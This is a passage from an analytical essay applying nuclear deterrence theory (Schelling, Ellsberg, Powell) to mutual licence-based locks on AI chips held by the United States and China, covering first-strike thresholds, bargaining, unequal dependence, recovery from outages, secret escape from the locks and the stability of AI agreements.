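A threat to let a licence lapse is also easier to believe than a threat of sabotage, because carrying it out is less dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States, in its 2018 nuclear posture review, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government that attacked an American data centre would be taking an enormous risk, so Washington might reasonably suspect that a threat to do so was a bluff. Letting a licence lapse is a much smaller step, and Beijing can offer to undo it the next day.

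In the peacetime condition, a milder punishment raises q but also lowers L, which makes the threat less frightening. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear threat has a 1 per cent chance of being carried out and would cause a loss of 100,000 units, while a threat to chips has a 95 per cent chance and would cause a loss of 100. The expected losses are 1,000 and 95. A highly credible threat to chips might therefore stop a government from seizing a commercial advantage but hardly affect its decision to go to war over Taiwan.

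The loss is even smaller because disabled chips can be restored. A government that expects to get its chips back in a month may decide to wait, using older chips that have no locks. But Beijing can still offer to restore the American licences in exchange for getting its own back.

Schelling reached the uncomfortable conclusion that if each side's ability to retaliate keeps the peace, people should welcome discoveries that make retaliation more terrible. He quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought deterrence might even require "super-dirty bombs". The equivalent for chips would be a lock that also shut down hospitals and power grids. Exempting hospitals and power grids would be humane, but it would weaken the threat.

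The threat may grow stronger even if the locks stay the same. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that economies could come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would destroy people's livelihoods. That would make L much larger, but it would also make a mistaken or reckless use of the keys far more harmful.

Governments can also add to an attacker's expected loss by threatening other kinds of retaliation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the United States has no clear policy for this and recommends committing in advance to responses such as economic sanctions if a hostile state attacks American AI infrastructure. It proposes a detailed, largely secret plan to guide officials and a shorter, deliberately vaguer public statement to warn adversaries. If Beijing expected sanctions as well as the loss of its chips, it could no longer escape all punishment by stealing its rival's signing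 key.

### Using the veto to bargain

A government can also use its key to bargain. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that in diplomacy "each party somewhat controls what the other wants", and that both can often get more by compromising than by acting alone. A veto over chips gives a state that is behind in AI some control over what the leading state wants most.

Suppose the United States is well ahead and plans a training run that worries Beijing. Beijing could threaten to stop renewing licences for American research chips in three months unless Washington accepts a limit on the run or shares the resulting model. Washington could make the same threat, but China would have less frontier research to lose. Washington might therefore take Beijing's demand seriously even though China's AI is worse.

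In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie consider treating such a veto as desirable, because AI research would then continue only with the consent of all the major powers. They think this would be more practical if the veto covered research chips and left chips running critical services under a fallback ruleset. Beijing could then hold up a training run without threatening American hospitals, which would make its threat to do so more believable in a dispute about research. But a government that won something by delaying one renewal could be tempted to delay the next.

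Hendrycks and Khoja hope such leverage would lead to firmer agreements. Rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt when neither can detect or stop cheating. If each can already interrupt the other's work, both have a reason to allow inspections, since a state that can show its project is harmless is less likely to have it interrupted. For chip locks, this would mean replacing the power to stop everything with narrower rules that both sides could check.

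The leading state might refuse to negotiate. Wildeford and Delaney note that American politicians could portray negotiation under threat as giving in to blackmail, and that the United States may not want to give up its chance of a decisive lead. A trailing state would also need its veto early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that whoever first controls AGI will dominate its rivals in every domain, leaving them unable to retaliate. If so, a system that powerful could probably also steal a signing key or get around the locks, making the veto useless by the time China most wanted it.

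## When fear of being second makes striking first pay

In the Taiwan story, officials in Washington might come to think that Beijing is about to stop signing licences for American chips. They would then expect to lose those chips even if they held back, and would have to decide whether it is worse to lose them before or after China loses its own.

### The burglar downstairs

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into attacking. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may fear that the householder is about to shoot, the householder may fear that the burglar fears this, and each layer of suspicion seems to add a reason to shoot first.

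In the simplest case, with two calculating players, the layers do not accumulate. Schelling gave each side a basic chance of attacking through irrationality or accident, and assumed that both sides knew both chances. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Waiting is then better as long as the other side's basic chance of attacking is below 50 per cent. If both chances are 20 per cent, both sides wait, and knowing the other's chance does not make either more likely to attack. If one side's chance is 80 per cent and the other's is 20, the side with the lower chance attacks in self-defence, and its rival, foreseeing this, attacks too. The likelihood of an attack therefore either stays at its basic level or jumps to certainty.

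Schelling then looked for conditions that would produce a gradual spiral. Frightened people might become more likely to shoot by mistake, which frightens the other person further. A government might also decide by vote, with some members readier to strike than others. Each time the danger appears to grow, a few more members favor striking, and the rival has more to fear from the next vote. A real cabinet in a crisis is probably more like this than like a single cool-headed player. But even two cool-headed players can spiral if they rely on imperfect warning systems. When an attack seems more likely, each has a reason to set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely and gives the other side more to fear.

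### How much fear it takes

A small model shows when fear would justify disabling a rival's chips. Suppose a government loses *a* if it disables the rival's chips first, *b* if the rival disables its chips first, and nothing if both wait. The loss *a* is the expected loss from retaliation minus whatever the government gains by striking. In the earlier peacetime example, Washington expected to lose 90 to retaliation and gain 40, so *a* would be 50. Let *p* be the government's estimate of the probability that the rival is about to act.

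Striking costs *a*. Waiting costs *b* if the rival acts and nothing if it does not, so the expected cost of waiting is *p* × *b*. Striking first pays when

p × b > a, or p > a/b

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, and his version allows peace to have any value:

critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) / (value of peace − value of being second)

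This becomes a/b when peace is worth zero. The table uses illustrative numbers, with *b* fixed at 10.

| Belief that the rival is about to act | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice if a = 9 | Better choice if a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 3 | Wait | Wait |
| 60 per cent | 6 | Wait | Strike |
| 95 per cent | 9.5 | Strike | Strike |

When *a* is 9, the threshold is 0.9, so officials would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that Beijing was about to act. Intelligence agencies can rarely be that confident. When *a* is 4, the threshold is 0.4, so a suspicion that is more likely wrong than right can be enough.

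If moving second brings no extra loss, *a* equals *b* and the threshold is 1. Even officials certain that Beijing will stop signing tomorrow gain nothing by stopping today, and if they might be mistaken, they do better to wait. Ellsberg wanted American nuclear forces to approach this condition, so that Soviet leaders would prefer to wait even if they were sure an attack was coming.

When *a* is smaller than *b*, the model has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. If each government expects the other to wait, both wait, because striking would bring a loss that waiting avoids. If each expects the other to strike, both strike, because waiting would bring a larger loss. Both equilibria exist whether *a* is 9 or 4, but the value of *a* changes how much fear it takes to move the governments from mutual restraint to mutual striking.

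The model assumes that a government that decides to strike will strike before its rival. If the rival might be striking at the same moment, and each has an even chance of being first, the threshold rises to 2a/(a + b), which is about 0.95 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. A government therefore has less reason to strike if it doubts it would be first.

In another version of Schelling's game, the players take turns, and small risks on each turn add up. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that Beijing will disable American chips for reasons of its own, the chance that it will do so within 51 days is just over 40 per cent. With a threshold of 0.4, a government that expected the crisis to last 51 days should strike on the first day, even though nothing alarming has happened yet. With a threshold of 0.9, it would have to expect a crisis of about 230 days before striking on the first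 day made sense.

### Backing down

The small model doesn't let governments give way, though they usually can. The political scientist Robert Powell thought strategists had focused too narrowly on the advantage of going first. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) starts from the usual argument that striking first can look like the least bad option even when the enemy is sure to retaliate terribly, but only if going first has an advantage and war seems likely enough. It then studies games that remain completely stable despite a first-strike advantage. Four general conditions together guarantee this result, so a first-strike advantage is only one of several factors that decide whether a crisis is stable.

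Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes a crisis as a series of choices between backing down and accepting a little more risk. Suppose that by giving way over the Taiwan blockade, Washington would lose 3 and end the danger to its chips. If *a* is 4, *b* is 10 and *p* is 60 per cent, Washington would lose less by striking than by waiting, but it would lose least by giving way. A first strike is rational only if it is better than both alternatives. But if Beijing might disable the chips even after winning the concession, Washington would lose 3 and still fear an attack.

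*Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009) also shows that, in a certain class of games, a crisis among M nuclear superpowers is completely stable if the threshold for striking exceeds (M − 1)/M, which is one half for two powers. Roughly, this is because the chance of Washington going first and the chance of Beijing going first cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot both exceed 50. If each government needs a more than 50 per cent chance that the other will go first to justify a strike, at least one of them never has enough reason. Once the other government realises this, it has no first strike to fear.

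By that standard, a threshold of 0.9 looks safe and 0.4 does not. The comparison is only suggestive, because in the small model the two governments decide at the same moment, and each can be certain that the other will strike. The formula also suggests caution about giving more states the power to disable chips. With three states that can each disable the others' chips, the threshold would have to exceed two thirds.

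### What could make it worse to be second

The answer now depends on how much larger *b* is than *a*. An instant shutdown could make the difference large, but how much of it would remain if licences expired slowly?

Suppose Washington and Beijing each renew the licences on the other's chips every morning, so that the chips always have 90 days left. If Washington stops renewing, Beijing notices the next morning and stops too. Chinese chips fail 90 days after Washington's last renewal, and American chips fail a day later. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that the danger of a crisis depends on the incentives to go first and on how far leaders can control escalation. Licences that expire this slowly might help with both, since they reduce the gain from a surprise cutoff and give officials three months to talk.

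Washington could time a military operation to the outage, sending its fleet in during the hours when Chinese systems were down and American ones were not. Armed forces tend to favour such plans, and CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, warns that their desire to exploit surprise early in a conflict could add to the pressure to pre-empt. A 90-day licence removes the surprise, because Beijing would know the date of the outage. It could also move essential work to chips without locks, and would have to get through only one day before the American chips stopped as well.

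A power cut could defeat this protection, because in Petrie's 2025 design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance. Washington could stop signing licences and then sabotage the electricity supply to Chinese data centres. Even a brief blackout would leave chips with 89 days remaining unable to restart, so they would stop working immediately rather than when their allowance ran out. A lock that kept its count through a power cut would solve this problem, but the owner could then tamper with the stored number.

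If AI systems in data centres detect and block intrusions, the country whose chips stop first is exposed to hackers while its rival is still protected. Hackers might then go after the signing key it needs to retaliate. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, treat interference with command systems as one of the main ways new technology could upset the nuclear balance, and an AI outage could make such interference easier. Ninety days should be enough to bring in older chips or more staff. A fallback ruleset that kept cyber defence running would help even more, if engineers could build one.

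The first mover can start preparing substitutes before it stops signing licences. Suppose Washington prepares secretly for 60 days, and either country needs 90 days to move its essential work onto unlocked chips. With daily licences, Washington has about 61 days before its chips lock, and Beijing has one or two. With 90-day licences, Washington has about 150 days and Beijing has 90, so both finish in time. But if the move takes a year because someone has to manufacture the replacement chips, Washington keeps its full 60-day lead.

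**A power that may soon disappear.** Slow licences make this problem worse. Suppose Washington learns that Chinese engineers will have a way around the locks by 1 December. With daily licences, it can wait until late November to decide. With 90-day licences, it must stop signing by about 2 September, perhaps before anyone has time to check the intelligence.

Strategists distinguish a pre-emptive attack, which a state makes because it expects to be attacked soon, from a preventive one, which it makes because its position is getting worse. Van Evera links pre-emption to the advantage of striking first and prevention to closing windows of opportunity. Powell (2006) argues that both share the same underlying mechanism, in which large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. Ellison and colleagues call the resulting pressure in a crisis "use-them-or-lose-them".

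When a side's power to disable chips is vanishing, waiting also brings a loss. Suppose Washington expects to lose 3 if both sides wait, because its leverage over Chinese chips will be gone. With *a* at 4 and *b* at 10 as before, Ellsberg's formula gives (4 − 3)/(10 − 3), so the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.14. If Washington expected to lose more than 4 this way, it would have a reason to strike even if it had no fear of Beijing.

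### Why a faster weapon could backfire

Governments that worry about being second may want a quicker way to disable the other side's chips. Ellsberg's main example, a proposal to put unprotected, slow-to-launch American missiles in Europe, suggests that this would be a mistake. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, because a surprise Soviet attack could destroy most of them on the ground, but they would be very useful in an American first strike. Soviet leaders would therefore have more to lose by waiting, and less fear would be enough to make them attack.

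A stop command has much the same defect. It works best against a rival that is not expecting it, and it is weak as retaliation. If Washington added stop commands to a licence scheme, Beijing's *b* would rise and its threshold would fall, so Washington would have more to fear from Beijing.

Schelling concluded that a country facing a nervous rival can benefit from visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise. For chips, this would mean giving up stop commands in a way that the rival's engineers could verify.

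### How much armed forces depend on the chips

The size of *b* also depends on what the military uses the chips for. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider has described a "capability/vulnerability paradox" in digital warfare, in which the technology that makes an army more effective also gives its enemy something valuable to disrupt. The enemy then has a reason to attack early, and the army has a reason to fight while the technology still works.

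In the small model, depending on AI does not by itself make striking first more attractive, because the striker expects to lose its own chips in retaliation. If greater dependence adds 6 to both losses, *a* goes from 4 to 10 and *b* from 10 to 16. The threshold then rises from 0.4 to about 0.63, so both governments become more cautious. But if AI matters most in the first days of a war, the extra loss falls mainly on whichever side loses its chips first. Adding 6 to *b* alone lowers the threshold to 0.25. Schneider's paradox is therefore most worrying for armed forces that would need data-centre AI immediately and could manage without it later.

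Evidence shows that armed forces are adopting AI, but not that they would be unable to fight without it. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI would have a "tailored" role in nuclear command, helping people to understand a situation and decide faster. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the nuclear command network has more than 250 systems on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space, automated to varying degrees. The institute says it is unclear how closely AI-enabled conventional systems, such as missile defences, will become entangled with nuclear command.

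This evidence is not enough to put a number on *b*. A command centre that uses AI to work faster may still function without it. A drone or ship may carry its own chips, which would keep running if a lock stopped only those in data centres. AI has also improved so much since early 2025 that testimony from then is an uncertain guide to what armed forces use at the end of 2026.

Governments can influence how much they depend on AI. Ellison and colleagues advise European states to consider limiting AI in military systems, especially those that help to decide on the use of force, as a signal of restraint towards China. If Washington and Beijing made sure that such systems could run without data-centre AI, each would have less reason to fear striking second. But generals who turn down a useful tool in peacetime may look foolish if war comes.

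### When the prize is enormous

Some critics think deterrence fails whatever the size of *a* and *b*, because no threatened loss could outweigh the gain from winning the AI race. This is often called the jackpot objection. In the peacetime condition, it would mean that G, the gain from striking, is larger than any loss retaliation could cause.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formal argument for why the danger of a global catastrophe might not slow such a race. Suppose, for illustration, that the first state to deploy AGI gains 100 if all goes well, while its rival gains nothing. There is also a 20 per cent chance that the system causes a disaster worth −1,000 to each state, whichever deploys it. Going first is worth 80 − 200, or −120, and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Both are terrible, but going first is better by 80. If the disaster is worth −10,000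 instead, the values become −1,920 and −2,000, and going first is still better by 80.

The disaster does not affect the comparison because it hurts both states equally no matter which one causes it. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region widens as the potential disaster gets worse. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but a state might if the prize were control of the world and its rival would otherwise build it.

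One reply is that the advantage of being first may not arrive all at once. The Modern War Institute points out that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb a technology often matters more than inventing it first. Leads in AI may be short and hard to recognise. Uncertainty about who is ahead could make leaders less willing to strike, although the institute accepts that it could also encourage an arms race. This argument lowers the risk of a strike only if leaders share the institute's doubts, because officials who expect a large, sudden advantage from being first will act on that belief even if they are wrong.

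*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The paper responds that their model describes states choosing whether to begin a race, whereas its own describes a race already under way. If both are right, as they could be, a mutual arrangement over chips would have a much better chance if the two countries agreed to it early.

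The best reply is that retaliation with chip locks falls on the state that struck first. A global disaster harms both states whoever goes first, so it cancels out of the decision to strike. The paper itself finds that private losses, such as those from retaliation, can close the suicide region if they are large enough. A state that disables its rival's chips to win the race and then loses its own can also no longer train the system it needed to win, however large the prize.

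This reply fails when one side is close to AGI. If Washington were two months from AGI and its chips were licensed for another 90 days, it could disable China's chips, ignore the retaliation and reach AGI before its own chips stopped. Shorter licences would remove that opportunity, but they would also bring back much of the danger of a sudden outage in an ordinary crisis.

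## Unequal stakes and secret escape from the locks

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and the two might also depend on locked chips to very different degrees. The case for deterrence has so far been based on the assumption that both have roughly the same amount to lose. Retaliation is a weaker deterrent against a government with little to lose, and a government that has secretly freed its own chips from the locks has no reason to fear losing its licences.

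### How much each side has

Nearly every advanced AI chip goes through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show fairly well where the chips end up. The research group Epoch AI estimates from these records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still rising and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18 per cent, but many of its chips are weaker models. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay from November 2026, also puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one.

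China's share is even smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

The share of this computing power that a mutual lock could cover depends on who makes the chips and how fast new ones replace the old. The world's total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, last year's total is 30 per cent of this year's, so chips less than a year old supply the other 70 per cent. If American capacity kept growing this fast and every new chip had a lock, locked chips would supply 80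 per cent of it after about 16 months, but the locks would first take years to develop.

In China, locks fitted only by American companies would cover a much smaller share of chips. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of figures from the market researcher IDC, gives Nvidia 34 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28 per cent. Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44 per cent in a year, while Huawei's had risen 86 per cent. These figures count chips rather than computing power, but they suggest that American locks would cover about a third of China's new supply. A treaty that also put locks in Huawei's chips could cover nearly all of it, if Washington found a way to trust chips made in Chinese factories.

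### When one side loses 80 per cent and the other 30

Suppose that if each country disabled all the chips it could in the other, the United States would lose 80 per cent of its usable computing power and China 30 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they roughly match what the figures above imply if American companies fitted locks to everything they made and Beijing received a key. The table uses each country's share of world computing power as its starting stock and includes the reverse case for comparison.

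| | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any strike | 72 | 10 | 7 to 1 |
| US loses 80 per cent, China 30 | 14.4 | 7 | 2 to 1 |
| US loses 30 per cent, China 80 | 50.4 | 2 | 25 to 1 |

If both sides lost the same percentage, the ratio between them would not change, but if the percentages differ, the side that loses the smaller percentage ends up relatively stronger, even after full retaliation. A Chinese government that cared mainly about closing the gap could therefore welcome the exchange in the middle row.

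The peacetime condition for deterrence, q × L > G, fails in the same way. Suppose each government's loss L is the percentage of its own computing power that retaliation would stop, its gain G is half the percentage it can stop on the other side, and the probability of retaliation q is 90 per cent. Washington would gain 15 by striking first and expect to lose 72, so it would hold back. Beijing would gain 40 and expect to lose 27, so it would not be deterred. Beijing has more to gain because America depends heavily on locked chips, and less to lose because China depends on them lightly.

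The shares of computing power that each side can disable need not match exactly. With these numbers, Beijing would hold back if retaliation could stop more than about 44 per cent of Chinese computing power. Washington could also leave the locks off some of its own chips, until Beijing could stop less than 54 per cent of American capacity. Either change would restore deterrence on both sides, though it would probably be hard to persuade Beijing that America needs more unlocked chips.

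Percentages also exaggerate what the larger country would lose. A government that keeps a fifth of its chips will run its most important work on them. In the middle row, the United States still has twice as much computing power as China, probably enough for its intelligence analysis and cyber defence. Most of the American loss would fall on companies and their customers, which would be very expensive but might not decide the outcome of a blockade.

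### The country at the hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of its position in an economic network to coerce others. Trade, finance and communications often run through a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it or cut a rival off, and the rival cannot respond in kind if it has no comparable hub. As an example, Kellerman cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic flows through data centres in Northern Virginia, which has allegedly helped the National Security Agency to monitor communications abroad.

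Kellerman applies the idea to chip locks. The United States dominates chip design, though not manufacturing, and Nvidia has between 70 and 95 per cent of the market for AI chips. A tracking or disabling mechanism that Nvidia adds to a design ends up in data centres around the world. The power this gives Washington depends on the imbalance, and Kellerman expects that power to fade if China develops good alternatives. The shipment figures suggest it is already fading inside China.

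Kellerman was writing about a switch that only Americans could use. If Beijing also had a key, it could use the same hub against the United States. American companies design a larger share of the chips in American data centres than in Chinese ones, so a lock built into their designs would cover a larger share of American computing power than of Chinese. The 80 and 30 per cent in the example come from this difference. Most of the computing power exposed to the locks would be American.

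Each threat to withhold licences may also reduce dependence on locked chips, because it gives the threatened country a reason to buy chips that need no licence. Later threats may then be weaker. China could turn to its already large domestic chip industry. The United States would have to ask its own companies to go back to making unlocked chips, which they know how to do.

### Getting computing power back

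The harm from disabling chips also depends on how long they stay disabled. A country that lost its licences could recover in four ways. This has never happened between two states, so the recovery times in the table are inferences from the licence designs and the chip market.

| Way to recover | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The rival restores the licences | Hours to a day for connected data centres | The rival must agree |
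| Moving work to unlocked chips at home | Days with preparation, months without | There may be too few of them |
| Renting computing power abroad | Days to weeks | Foreign chips may have the same locks |
| Making new chips without locks | Months with existing factories, years with new ones | Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips |

Restored licences are by far the fastest remedy, but only the rival can provide them. Unlocked chips at home are the safest, because nobody abroad can disable them. China would have its Huawei chips, at least under a treaty that left them unlocked, but this reserve is modest by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, according to Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about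 China’s compute gap*.

Renting computing power abroad would help China far more than the United States, because China would have less to replace. Epoch AI's figures put about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power outside both countries. If China lost 30 per cent of its own, it would need to replace 3 per cent of the world total, a sixth of what is available elsewhere. The American loss would be nearly 58 per cent of the world total, more than three times what is available elsewhere. Chinese customers already rent some of this foreign capacity, which Epoch AI notes is generally permitted under American export controls, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists. But Washington could quickly tighten those rules, and a foreign data centre full of American chips might depend on the same licences.

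New production is slower, but existing factories could still replace the losses within months if they kept running. If the United States kept adding chips at the recent pace, and the new chips had no locks, it would make up for an 80 per cent loss in about six months. China could make up for its 30 per cent loss in under three months if it grew equally fast. But the pace has slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If total capacity grew at that rate, the United States would need nearly eight months instead of six. A country that needed more factories would wait much longer, because additional manufacturing capacity takes years to build, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

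A crisis over Taiwan would change all of this. If a blockade led Washington to consider withholding licences, it would also cut off the chips the United States needed to recover from Beijing's retaliation. The United States would then have to replace a larger share of its chips than China would, and would be less able to do so.

### How much loss would slow AI development

Some governments might disable chips to delay a rival's AI programme rather than to win a battle. A published model of military strikes on American and Chinese data centres gives an idea of how much computing power they would have to remove. It starts from forecasts of each country's computing power and of software progress. The modeller then removes part of a country's computing power and measures how much later that country reaches a given level of AI.

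A single attack on 50 to 90 per cent of existing capacity caused very little delay, because countries add more chips each year than the year before. If a country loses 90 per cent of its chips but keeps adding new ones on a schedule that would have multiplied its capacity by 3.3 each year, it has 73 per cent of its planned capacity after one year and 92 per cent after two.

Attacks on chip factories caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but they worked best early, before most of the chips were in place. In the harshest scenario, attacks destroyed 90 per cent of a country's chips at first and then 90 per cent of new chips each month. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

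The victim can also concentrate its remaining computing power. Suppose the leading AI company uses a fifth of its country's computing power and, as the model assumes, spends 37 per cent of that on serving customers. Its research then uses about 12.6 per cent of the national total. If the country loses 80 per cent of its chips and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the remainder for research alone, its research gets 18 per cent of the original total, more than before the attack, at the expense of everyone else who used AI. In the model, concentrating computing power nearly cancelled out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories.

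Unlike missiles, lapsed licences would stop new locked chips as well as old ones, so refusing to sign them would work more like a continuing campaign than a single raid, at least until the victim's factories switched to unlocked designs. Lapsed licences would also remove much of the advantage of a stronger air force. The modeller thought a pre-emptive Chinese strike almost infeasible because it would have to hit dozens of sites across the American mainland and would provoke a nuclear power. With a signing key, Beijing could stop the same data centres remotely.

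In a race measured in years, then, losing 80 per cent of chips may be less serious than it looks, and losing 30 per cent may hardly matter. But a three-year forecast is irrelevant to a navy that needs an answer this week, so a threat to the same chips can be much stronger in a blockade than in the contest over superintelligence. The model's estimates of delay also assume that software will keep improving quickly, partly because AI systems help with the research. If that assumption is wrong, losing chips would do more harm.

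### A secret way out

All of this assumes that the locks work on both sides. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie warn that a signatory that had found a way around the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign the next update. Everyone else's chips would then lock while its own kept running. The rule that gives every signatory a veto normally protects them from each other, but in this case it would let one of them attack the rest without harming itself.

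The nearest nuclear parallel is a secret missile defence. A rival that knows about a defence can at least build more missiles, but one that doesn't will keep trusting a deterrent that no longer works. If Beijing or Washington secretly escaped the locks, the other would be in the same position. Its key would still produce valid signatures, and its officials would learn that withholding them had no effect only after their own chips had stopped.

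The danger of a secret escape depends on how many chips a state could free and how quickly. Aarne and Petrie think that, ideally, a state would have to free each chip through laborious physical work, which would keep the escape small and give others time to notice. But they cannot rule out a software flaw that would free very large numbers at once. They say this possibility alone could make an agreement based on enforced rules unacceptable to important states.

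Cryptography is another shared point of failure. Anyone who could forge an authority's signature could license chips without its consent. An advance against encryption would not necessarily allow this, because the forger has to defeat the particular signature scheme that the chips check. No mutual chip lock exists yet, and no pair of rivals has chosen a scheme, so the cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 threaten no lock now in use, but they matter to anyone who might design one. In Petrie's security blocks the public number is part of the circuit, so if the scheme were broken five years later, the chips would stay vulnerable for the rest of their lives.

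### Why suspicion is enough to cause trouble

Mere suspicion that a rival has escaped the locks can weaken a government's confidence in deterrence. If Washington thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Beijing has secretly freed its chips, it must also allow a 40 per cent chance that the threat of retaliation would not deter Beijing. Beijing may be innocent, but it would find that hard to prove, because inspecting the chips it presents would not reveal whether it had secretly found a way around the locks.

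Washington has little reason to disable Chinese chips first if it suspects that Beijing has already escaped the locks, even though fear of being second would normally tempt it to do so. If Beijing has escaped, withholding its licences would only start the fight, and if it has not, Washington would have attacked an innocent party. Suspicion of a completed escape therefore makes a government less likely to use its signing key and more likely to turn to other measures, such as sabotage, an attack on the data centres themselves, or a secret programme to free its own chips. Aarne and Petrie expect that a one-sided escape could drive other states to drastic and destabilising action. If the escape still seems months away, a government is still tempted to use its key before it stops working.

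Hidden chips create a milder version of the problem. A state with a large reserve of unlocked chips has partly escaped already, even if it hasn't tampered with any locks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well an international agreement could find such reserves. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole. That leaves 3.36 million with smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They consider satellites reliable for finding data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but less reliable for smaller ones. As the amount of computing power that matters falls, they expect finding hidden capacity to be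 the first enforcement task to become unworkable.

Chips can also be genuinely lost. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government says that some chips have disappeared and nobody can tell whether it is lying. A licence requirement helps only if the locks on the missing chips still work, because the other signatories can then refuse to license those chips, and the government has little honest reason to object.

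Rivals could also make escape harder by building the lock together. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one designed and made by each bloc, and locking the device whenever their outputs disagree. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to escape the lock, though duplication would not help if both had the same undiscovered flaw. They also imagine nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. Duplication might raise the cost of the security from 5 to 10 per cent of the device, which seems cheap compared with the alternative.

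### When it pays to leave an agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a small model to ask whether two rivals would stick to an agreement on AI. Each can keep to it, or secretly break it to get ahead. Once the other side detects the violation, it abandons the agreement as well, and both race. Keeping to the agreement is stable when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

- **U(W)** is the value of winning the AI race, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement and the present balance of power.
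- **P(doom)** is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI.
- **P(W|D)** is the probability that the first side to break the agreement wins the race that follows.

Losing the race has a payoff of 0, the same as a catastrophe. The left side of the inequality is therefore a government's expected payoff from breaking the agreement, and the 1 on the right is its payoff from staying in it.

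In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. The agreement is stable as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning, because 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) is about 0.74. If inspectors catch violations quickly, that chance should stay near 50 per cent. The limit is sensitive to the value of winning, which is the least certain of the three numbers. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to about 56 per cent, so even a modest head start would make cheating attractive.

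If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile. The worst case for stability is a cheat who is certain to win, so P(W|D) is 1. The inequality then requires P(doom) to exceed 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when winning is worth 1.5. The report gives this threshold as 1/U(W), which would be two thirds. The two formulas agree only when winning is worth 2, and above that the report's threshold is too low. If winning were worth 4, the report's formula would give a threshold of 25 per cent, whereas the inequality requires 75.

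The assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe also makes the agreement look better than it is, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than see everyone destroyed. If defeat were worth, say, 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

America's larger stock of chips affects whether it would join the agreement. At the example's values, a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning outside the agreement would stay out. It would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country that is behind could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

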